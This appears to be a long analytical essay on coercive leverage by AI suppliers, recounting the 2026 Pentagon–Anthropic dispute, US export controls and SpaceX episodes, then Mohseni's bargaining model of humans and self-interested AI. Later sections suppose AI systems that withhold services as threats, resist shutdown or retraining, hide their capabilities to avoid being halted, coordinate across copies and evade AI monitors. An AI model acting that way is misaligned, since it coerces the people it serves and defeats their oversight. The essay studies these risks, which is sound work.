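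Weber found that American threats are more credible than European ones, because a president can act alone by executive order, yet the sanctions that the European Union imposes succeed more often. Targets willing to give in to the United States may have done so when threatened, before any sanctions were imposed. But the two may also make different demands of different countries, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

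The measured success rate of sanctions rises when threats are counted. *Sanction threats* (Morgan, 2025) concludes that sanctions look much more useful at the threat stage. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (Walentek et al., 2021) found that threats work much better when the economic cost to the target is higher. It also found that threats are most effective relative to imposed sanctions when the sender's resolve is less uncertain and its leaders would suffer more at home for backing down. These results support the idea that leverage matters only when the threat is also credible.

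Morgan and colleagues record 567 threats that stopped short of sanctions, but not all of them succeeded. In some cases, the government dropped the matter. They treat a threat as over if they can find no mention of it for a year. The data understate how well threats work by leaving out targets that change their policy before anybody threatens them, but may also overstate it if governments mainly threaten the targets they expect to give in.

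Evidence on links between particular issues is also mixed. Musgrave cites research by Michael Tomz that found little evidence that creditors got countries to repay their debts by threatening their trade, and research by Christina Davis that found linkage had sped up the opening of agricultural markets in international trade talks. None of these figures gives the probability that a threat by an AI supplier would succeed. They do suggest that a large potential loss doesn't guarantee a concession, and that someone may be using leverage even when there are no public cut-offs.

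### Whether AI suppliers face the same obstacles

Any answer for AI has to be inferred from these states and firms. An AI company may lose less from a cut-off than an oil or gas exporter would. If chips are scarce, it loses little because it can use the computing power it withdraws from one country to serve customers waiting elsewhere. If it has spare capacity, it loses the fees, as any other firm would. It can also show that it is serious with less loss by taking small steps that it can reverse within minutes, such as slowing the service or moving a customer to a weaker model. But a company that can only withdraw one model from every sector at once has to risk all its fees in the country, so a threat over a single grid rule may be hard to believe.

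Losing fees would not matter to an AI system acting for itself, unless it had its own money or was trying to protect its company's. The greater risk to it would be that the company would shut it down or retrain it. If its goals depended on continuing to operate, it would have more to lose than most suppliers do, so people might doubt its threats.

An AI company's promise to stop its threats once the target government complies seems no more credible than the same promise from any other supplier of a continuing service. The company's owners may change, and so may the government it answers to. The problem is probably worse for an AI system, which can't sign a contract that a court will enforce. Its company may also replace it within a year with a model that has no reason to honour the bargain, so the target government would get relief from one version of the system at most. Copies of the same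 model might keep a promise more consistently than a changing group of officials, but the target would need some way to check this in advance.

How much the target cares depends mainly on the demand, whoever makes it. A government that refuses to let a foreign company rewrite its grid rules would presumably be at least as unwilling to let an AI system do so, because giving in would set a precedent. But when a request is small and made in private, the people involved might never see a threat that they could refuse on principle. For example, an agent might ask the grid operator to relax one approval step, and its work for the banks might slow down until the operator agreed.

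An AI company has much less protection against retaliation than a state. A government can fine it, seize its local data centres or arrest its managers, unless the company's own government steps in. A company that serves several sectors also gives the target more ways to retaliate. If it threatens the banks over a grid rule, it might lose its contracts with the hospitals and the army, much as pressing Taiwan over textiles would have put Nixon's plans for China at risk.

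Internal resistance is the obstacle most likely to weaken for AI. An AI company has no Congress to attach its own demands to a threat, though its employees, investors and division heads may object. A single AI agent could have even fewer factions, with no State Department to bypass. This is less certain for a model running in many copies, because a copy working at a bank follows the bank's instructions and may have been trained to keep payments running whatever happens on the power grid. Fewer factions wouldn't necessarily lead to more linkage, since Nixon used his independence to force one link and to block another.

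Most of the parties that can veto an AI system's plans are outside it. The system depends on others for chips, electricity and legal permission to operate, and any of them could stop it far more easily than anyone could have overruled Nixon. But if the system runs a country's payments and nobody else can, switching it off causes the loss it threatened, so the veto is useful only to a country with a fallback.

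## Disputes over access to AI systems, 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes over access to AI illustrate some of these obstacles. In 2026, the US government had two disputes with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, first over how the military could use Claude and then over who could use two of the company's newest models. Two episodes from 2025 involve SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. They show what an owner or a state might do with a company that serves several sectors, though they don't concern AI. No AI system made a demand in any of the four cases, and the clearest use of linkage was by the US government, which was Anthropic's customer.

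### The Pentagon's demand and its threat

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military contractors built Claude into their own products. These facts, and most of what is known about the negotiations, come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government.

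Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the government decides which lawful operations the military carries out. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said afterward that one private company could not be left in charge of military rules and policies.

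On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency. He also mentioned using the Defense Production Act instead to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that the government needed it. Judge Lin later treated this contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

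Hegseth's first threat was issue linkage. He wanted a concession on military uses of Claude, but the losses he threatened included sales to civilian agencies and private companies. As the customer, the Pentagon could withdraw its own business and that of others. Including other customers made the threat much larger. The July agreement was worth at most 200 million dollars over two years, whereas Anthropic estimated that losing federal agencies and defence contractors could reduce its revenue in 2026 alone by several billion. The estimate is Anthropic's own, though the government offered no evidence against it.

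Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Both gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude, and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing it during that time.

The order quickly affected agencies that had no part in the dispute. The Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

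Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. Michael had written the risk assessment behind it, which described Anthropic as hostile and the risk as unacceptable. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

### Whether Anthropic was the one making threats

Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military, and Hegseth said its real aim was a veto over military operations. If they were right, Anthropic was using the military's dependence on Claude as leverage.

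The Pentagon had two main pieces of evidence. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeal, connects this with press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made the Pentagon doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the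 operation.

Anthropic's refusal doesn't look much like a threat under the test that separates threats from offers. The Pentagon had used Claude under these restrictions for about two years, so refusing to remove them left it no worse off than before. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company trying to exploit its customer's dependence would be unlikely to do. The Pentagon's best reply is that it was planning to use AI far more widely, and a restriction that hardly matters in a trial could matter a great deal in a war. But even on the Pentagon's account, Anthropic was using its position in defence to influence defence. It never suggested that it would withhold Claude from other parts of the government, such as the Treasury.

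### Two courts on a supplier's control of its model

Anthropic's leverage depended partly on whether it could stop or change Claude once the military was using it. In a ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not. A model running on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users ask it. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the usage restrictions, because they exist only in the contract. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it.

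The government changed its argument as this became clear. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually told the court that it was worried about a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The difference, it said, was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

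Judge Lin held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the designation went beyond what the older of the two procurement laws allows. That law concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage a system, and she read it as covering secret tampering, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

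Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld, by two votes to one, the decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read this law to cover the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might manipulate a product to deny its function. On that reading, the definition depends on Anthropic's conduct, regardless of its intentions.

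Anthropic told the appeals court, too, that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that the military had reason to fear that a model's constraints could make it stop working mid-operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

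Running a model on its own servers protects a customer from a sudden cut-off, but not from falling behind if it stops receiving new versions. Unlike a country that loses its payments service, such a customer loses almost nothing in the first week, and its loss grows only as other people's models improve. But this also gives it longer to find another supplier, so the threat to withhold updates should be weak wherever switching is possible. On the separate risk of tampering with an update, Judge Lin's point about testing seems strong, as long as the tests would catch a model that behaves badly only in rare situations.

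Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought the word "manipulate", which appears in the law alongside "sabotage", required deliberate deception. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. The majority thought Hegseth was entitled to make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and uncertain.

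### What the threat achieved

Replacing Claude has been harder than Hegseth suggested at the February meeting, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on classified military networks. In late October, nearly eight months after the designation, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cite press reports that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. They attribute the problem to decades of outsourcing, which left the military renting technology that it can't easily inspect or replace.

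Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, after the company announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together.

The Pentagon therefore harmed itself by carrying out its threat, and Anthropic still did not give in. The threat may have worked better on other AI companies. Toh and Mullins report that the Pentagon made agreements with some of them that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Those companies had just watched the government punish a competitor, but they might have signed anyway, since Hegseth said that no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns. Judge Henderson's warning would apply to the next company that raised them.

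The designation under the 2018 law has been in force since March. It stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The same three appeals judges refused to suspend it in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a fairly limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

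On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

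In this dispute, a state extended its power from one sector to others. Agencies that deal with taxes, nuclear safety and federal staff dropped Claude because of a disagreement about weapons and surveillance. The courts have since undone most of this linkage. Judge Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and the order against contractors' commercial dealings, while the appeals court upheld only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Unless higher courts change these rulings, the dispute is now confined to defence. The linkage lasted about a month, until Judge Lin's first injunction on 26 March, which was long enough to lose Anthropic some business and frighten many of its customers.

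### The export controls of June 2026

The second dispute began on 12 June, a few days after Anthropic launched two powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was again the supplier, but this time the dependent parties were its customers, including foreign ones. The Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

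Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had no practical way to sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check who their users were.

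The government cited urgent security concerns about the models. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases. It said they should do so through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The controls lasted less than three weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June, after his department reassessed the risk of the models ending up in the wrong hands, and said that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Access returned the next day. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government acted after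 Anthropic added more safeguards.

The Commerce Department's restrictions on two Anthropic models were probably not issue linkage. The department imposed them because of what the models could do, and lifted them when Anthropic made the models safer. Its stated reasons concerned only the models' security, and the controls ended without any reported change in Anthropic's terms for military use. This suggests that the department was not using them to press the company over autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. There are also no reports that the government asked any foreign government for a concession.

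Foreign customers still learned that the US government controlled their supply. They had no dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep serving them, so they could not have regained access by offering the company anything. European banks and hospitals that used Fable 5 lost it at the same moment, whether or not anyone had considered the effect on them. The damage was limited because the order covered only the two newest models, and customers could presumably go back to older ones.

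The episode gave governments another reason to rely less on American AI, as Prospect predicted, but it didn't clearly make American threats more effective. The June order showed that the United States was able and willing to cut off access, which makes the threat of a cut-off more credible. But the order also cut off allies that had refused no demand, so complying may not protect a country. Governments that doubt compliance will protect them have less reason to comply and more reason to pay for a fallback.

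The order's wide reach also made it damaging to the United States itself. A government that can't bar foreigners from a model without barring its own citizens will hesitate to use that power over a minor trade dispute. Better identity checks, like those Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider, would let American users keep their access during the next ban. They would also make it easier for the United States to threaten one country at a time.

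### SpaceX's spacecraft and Starlink

SpaceX carries astronauts for NASA, launches satellites for the military and runs the Starlink internet service. In June 2025, its Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the International Space Station. NASA's main fallback was to buy seats from Russia.

President Trump made the first threat on 5 June. Musk had been attacking his tax and spending bill, and Trump wrote that an easy way to save money would be to end the government's contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. Musk replied on his social network, X, that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. He withdrew the threat within hours, after a stranger on X advised both men to calm down, and Dragon kept flying.

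Trump came closer to linking issues than Musk did, since he answered criticism of a tax bill by threatening SpaceX's government contracts. He didn't say what Musk would have to do to keep them, so the threat may have been more anger than bargaining. Musk's reply stayed within one sector. He threatened to withdraw a service that SpaceX provided under those contracts, and he made no demand about the tax bill. Carrying out the threat would also have lost him a great deal of NASA's money, which may be why it lasted only an evening. Still, the episode shows how few people need to agree before a company controlled by one man makes a threat. Musk made his by posting a message, whereas Nixon had to work around his own State Department to link textiles to Okinawa.

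The other episode is closer to the invented case of the payments company and the grid. Ukraine's army and many of its civilian services relied on Starlink during the war with Russia. In February 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink unless it agreed to a deal on its critical minerals. According to Reuters, they did so after President Volodymyr Zelensky turned down an initial American proposal. Musk called the report false. In March, he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then said he would never do so or use it as a bargaining chip.

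Ukraine kept its Starlink service and signed a minerals agreement with the United States on 30 April. That doesn't show that a threat worked, because Ukraine also wanted American weapons and intelligence and had its own reasons to give the United States a stake in its economy. The United States had also suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for a time in March, so the effect of any threat about Starlink is very hard to isolate.

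If the report was accurate, the American government practiced linkage across sectors by using a private company's communications service to seek a concession on mining. Musk's denial isn't conclusive, since officials could have raised the possibility without consulting him. His promise doesn't settle what would have happened if they had insisted. He could have refused, but the government was one of SpaceX's largest customers and licensed its launches, so it had ways to punish him for refusing. Ukraine would have had to guess whether it was Musk or Trump who could turn off its internet, and a concession that satisfied one might not have satisfied the other.

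## When the AI system itself is the bargaining party

The parties to these disputes were governments, companies and their owners, but an AI system that pursued its own goals could bargain too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what people could expect from such a bargain, though it considers humanity and AI systems as a whole rather than one country and its supplier. It argues that one side can end up worse off than if the two had never met, even when they reach a peaceful agreement that both prefer to no agreement.

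A party can be right to accept a bargain and still end up worse off than before the other side made its threat. A bargain guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, and the other side may be able to push that below what the party had at the start. A shopkeeper who pays a protection racket is better off than one whose shop burns down, but worse off than before the racket arrived.

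### A bargain that leaves people worse off

In Mohseni's model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productively humans use resources. Before AI, humans have everything and *s* is 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI makes people more productive, so they can reach the baseline with a smaller share. If *s* rises to 3, they need only a third of the resources.

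The AI's payoff is what it produces towards its own goal, plus the human payoff multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that represents its alignment. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to keep their workforce and institutions going. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full level, where θ represents its independence from humans.

The first theorem covers an AI with an alignment of zero. Human cooperation adds a fraction 1 − θ to what such an AI could produce, so it gains from a deal only if humans get less than that fraction of the resources. If humans need a share *x*ₕ to match their baseline, and this is also enough to sustain their workforce, a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists exactly when

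θ < 1 − *x*ₕ.

When humans need a third of the resources, the AI's independence must be below two thirds. The AI's capability doesn't change this threshold, because greater capability increases its output by the same proportion with or without human help.

Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Let γ be that damage as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. A fully independent AI would accept a deal that left humans above their baseline only if γ were greater than *x*ₕ, which is a third in this example. The AI would then be making concessions to avoid harm and would do better if humans didn't exist, so Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as mutually beneficial. If the harm humans can do stays the same while the AI's output grows, γ shrinks towards zero.

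The theorem shows when a good deal exists, but the parties may reach a different one. Mohseni uses a weighted version of Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the share that maximises

(human gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI's gain)^*p*,

where each gain is measured from that side's disagreement point. The AI's bargaining power, *p*, stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit.

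The human disagreement point is 0.569 if humans lose 10 per cent of the baseline when bargaining fails, and 0.253 if they lose 60 per cent. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to an AI with no alignment, an independence of 0.3 and a bargaining power of 0.75. If bargaining fails, this AI loses only human help.

| Baseline lost if bargaining fails | Human disagreement point | Human share in the agreement | Human payoff |
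|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.569 | 37 per cent | 0.675 |
| 60 per cent | 0.253 | 23 per cent | 0.493 |

In both rows, any human share between a third and 70 per cent would leave both sides better off than if they had never met, but the parties agree on such a share only in the first row. In the second, humans had 0.632 before AI but accept 0.493 because they would get only 0.253 without an agreement. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, the human payoff falls to the disagreement point.

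Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal good for both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but an AI with no alignment agreed to such a deal in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, only alignment keeps humans above their baseline. When humans need a third of the resources, the required alignment weight is at least 0.35 if the AI's capability is 1, and at least 0.98 if it is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 as long as the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to that of humans. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it could be false. An AI whose goals can be satisfied needs less alignment.

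### How integration could make failure more costly

In Mohseni's account, when talks fail, humans fall below their baseline because they lose a fight or because the AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. Withdrawing a service could have the same effect, though this is an inference and not part of the paper. If the banks have kept their clerks and the grid operator its control room, a cut-off takes away what people gained from AI and returns them roughly to their baseline of 0.632. They fall below it only if the staff have left and nobody maintains the old equipment.

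The fall can be much larger when an AI serves several sectors. Suppose again that one team of emergency engineers can run either payments or dispatch. People lose 10 per cent of their baseline if one service stops and 60 per cent if both stop. Their disagreement point is 0.569 when the AI controls one service and 0.253 when it controls both. With everything else the same, the agreed human payoff drops from 0.675 to 0.493, although the AI is no more capable.

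Most of that drop occurs because the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. If the joint loss equalled that sum, 20 per cent, people would get 0.637, still slightly above their baseline.

Other things may not stay equal as an AI system serves more sectors. The system may make people more productive, which reduces the share they need, and it may have more to lose if people shut it out. But running power stations and chip factories could make the AI less dependent on people as well as making people more dependent on it. Control of electricity may therefore matter more than control of payments, even if losing either would hurt people equally. People can also train new staff after a cut-off, so their loss would shrink over time, whereas in the model it is fixed.

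### Goals, and copies that share them

The AI's preferences in the model only summarise what AI systems reliably do. Mohseni makes no claim about the systems' inner states, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make the same reservation when they describe AI systems as holders of power. If a payments system reliably slowed down until its operators gave it more computing power, it would count as a bargaining party whether or not it wanted anything in the human sense.

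If AI remains a tool, the model still applies, but the second party is whoever controls the AI, and alignment means how much that party cares about everyone else. In that case, the company and the state again hold the power.

Most of Mohseni's results treat all AI systems as one party. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as one. According to Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, copies amount to a single decision-maker when they have identical goals and can coordinate.

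Copies with the same weights may still have different goals. The bank's copy may have goals only for payments, and the grid's copy only for dispatch. But training might also have given both a shared goal, such as keeping their model in use, in which case a concession to either could serve both.

Copies of an AI model may coordinate more easily than people do. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how people coordinate without talking by using focal points, which are answers that stand out to everyone. For example, when players win a prize for naming the same positive whole number, they tend to say 1. Two copies of a model would presumably find the same answers obvious, and each could predict the other by asking what it would do itself. If this conjecture is right, cutting the connection between the banks' copy and the grid's copy would not fully stop them from coordinating.

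AI systems with different designs could also act together. Goldstein suggests they might hold online polls, pool money in cryptocurrency and punish defectors with cyberattacks, and that these steps could lead to a government of their own. He expects differences in design to make coordination harder, and cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate.

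Whether AI systems act together could matter more to people than how much they lose if talks fail. Mohseni shows that if two or more AI systems compete for human help, and people can work with only one, the bidding can raise the human share as high as 1 − θ. In the example, that share is 70 per cent of the resources, worth 0.878 to humans, compared with 0.675 or 0.493 when they face a single AI.

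AI systems that watch one another become less reliable monitors as misalignment spreads among them. Mohseni models a population in which aligned variants leave a third of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and variants multiply in proportion to what they keep. Aligned monitors catch 90 per cent of misaligned variants and take half of what each one has, but the monitors come from the same population. Misaligned variants die out if they start below about 26 per cent of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. If every copy of a model has the same flaw, misaligned variants start at 100 per cent of the population, well above the threshold.

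### Whether AI will stop needing people

Mohseni assumes, but does not claim to show, that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable. Independence would be complete if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. But new tasks for people may keep appearing. AI can also become more capable without becoming more independent, since a model that proves hard theorems may still need somebody to replace a burnt-out electrical transformer.

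Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that people could remain useful even to an AI that is better than them at everything. If computing power is limited, the AI does best to use it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something. To stay above their baseline, they must add more than the share of resources they need. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

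People may end up worse off long before AI can do without them. Mohseni traces an illustrative path on which capability, independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict rise together. On that path, people fall below their baseline when the AI's independence is only about 0.34, roughly half the level at which a good deal becomes impossible.

The model also mostly treats humans as one party, though an AI may depend on some of them more than others. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one computed example, a twentieth of the population controls the AI's computing supply. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above baseline when independence is 0.5, although much of that gap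 comes from assuming that they have less bargaining power and more to lose. The middle-sized country with the payments service is probably in the weaker group, because dozens of countries can offer any data-centre sites that AI systems need.

### Whether the two sides would reach an agreement

Mohseni is concerned with what people would agree to, while Goldstein asks whether humans and AI would agree at all. As in the earlier example of two states disputing 100 dollars, some division would suit both sides better than fighting. He thinks humans and AI are unusually likely to fail to agree on one, because they may disagree about who would win or be unable to trust each other's promises.

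Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its odds in a conflict, and there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from. People who regard AI as a docile tool may think they are certain to win and see nothing to negotiate. Mohseni adds that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI with such abilities gains by hiding them, as long as hiding them is easy and likely to work. This is the opposite of a supplier's usual bluff, which exaggerates its strength.

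An AI's promises are hard to rely on because AI keeps getting stronger. An AI that accepts terms this year may be able to demand better ones next year, so people might prefer to act while they still can. Goldstein points out that an off switch is especially hard to bargain over, because an AI that agrees to one gives up some of the power it would need in later talks.

In a two-stage example, Mohseni finds that people often halt AI development even though both sides could gain from continuing. This happens in 65 per cent of the cases considered when the AI has no alignment, and in 86 per cent when its alignment is 0.8. The partly aligned AI offers people such a good deal at first that they have more to lose by continuing. The problem disappears only once alignment passes about 0.995.

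Goldstein also worries that a conflict would have no natural stopping places. Human armies have often stopped at rivers and borders or refrained from using gas, because both sides recognised the same lines and had something similar to protect. AI systems may have no cities or civilians to protect. One inference from Goldstein's argument is that the boundary between two sectors might serve as such a line in a dispute over services, with both sides understanding that a dispute about the grid should not spread to other sectors. If so, integration may have another disadvantage, because when one system runs both payments and power, neither side can easily tell whether a disruption has crossed the line on purpose.

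Salib and Goldstein propose to make peace between humans and AI systems more attractive by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Under current law, an AI's owner can switch it off or retrain it whenever its goals don't fit, so an AI with different goals has reason to resist and people have reason to act first. Courts could not enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since there might be nobody left to sue, but they can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a medical discovery. If these bargains continue long enough, they become worth more to both sides than victory.

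The proposal covers AI of moderate power, roughly at human level. Salib and Goldstein exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from people. Mohseni accepts that rights support trade while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules, but argues that this ends when the AI stops depending on people. Contract rights might also give an AI lawful leverage. An AI that can sign contracts can decline to renew them, and if it runs the payments system, its refusal could do as much harm as a threat that a court would forbid.

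Barnett is more hopeful. He too favours legal rights for AI systems in his December 2024 post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*. The discussion below the post includes an argument Mohseni credits to him, that as people become less important to the economy, they become easier to harm, but harming them also becomes less useful. For example, hunter-gatherers are few and weak, but they almost never stand in the way of anyone else's plans.

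A critic in the same discussion objected that a negotiated settlement can amount to extortion. An AI could demand money for not releasing a pandemic, and people would gladly pay, but five minutes later it or another AI could demand far more. The reply was that people would still be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because the economy creates more value overall and they could at least expect a comfortable retirement.

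Mohseni's model shows that this doesn't follow. In the second row of the table, people and the AI produce more together than the AI could alone, yet people end up below their baseline. Mohseni agrees that if AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, people would keep their 0.632 even if talks failed. That is less reassuring for people who rely on AI for essential services. An AI with no reason to harm them may also have no reason to keep their payments running, and if they have no fallback, losing that service could hurt them as much as an attack.

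### Losing influence when nobody makes a threat

People could also lose influence without any bargaining. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human work and thought. As AI replaces people, that need fades, and people may end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*). Mohseni compares this to states that depend little on their citizens' taxes, which tend to be less accountable to those citizens.

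Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them from achieving their goals.

The energy regulator's safety rule could stop working in this way. The law would still require an engineer to approve every large change in dispatch, but after ten years of AI dispatch, engineers might no longer know enough to refuse one. This wouldn't be coercion, because nobody would have demanded anything, and the government would never get a chance to refuse. Precautions against threats, such as a rule that suppliers may not tie one contract to another, would not prevent it.

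Mohseni cites Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural selection favors AIs over humans* as an informal forerunner. Hendrycks is concerned about systems that make themselves hard to remove. A system wouldn't have to plan this. If operators retire the versions that are easy to replace and keep the ones that other services rely on, the versions still running after a few years will tend to be hard to remove.

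Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why people might hesitate to switch such a system off. An organisation may still have the legal authority and physical means to stop it but no workable alternative, which makes intervention harder. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, and propose keeping independent backup systems, retaining human expertise and rehearsing the transition.

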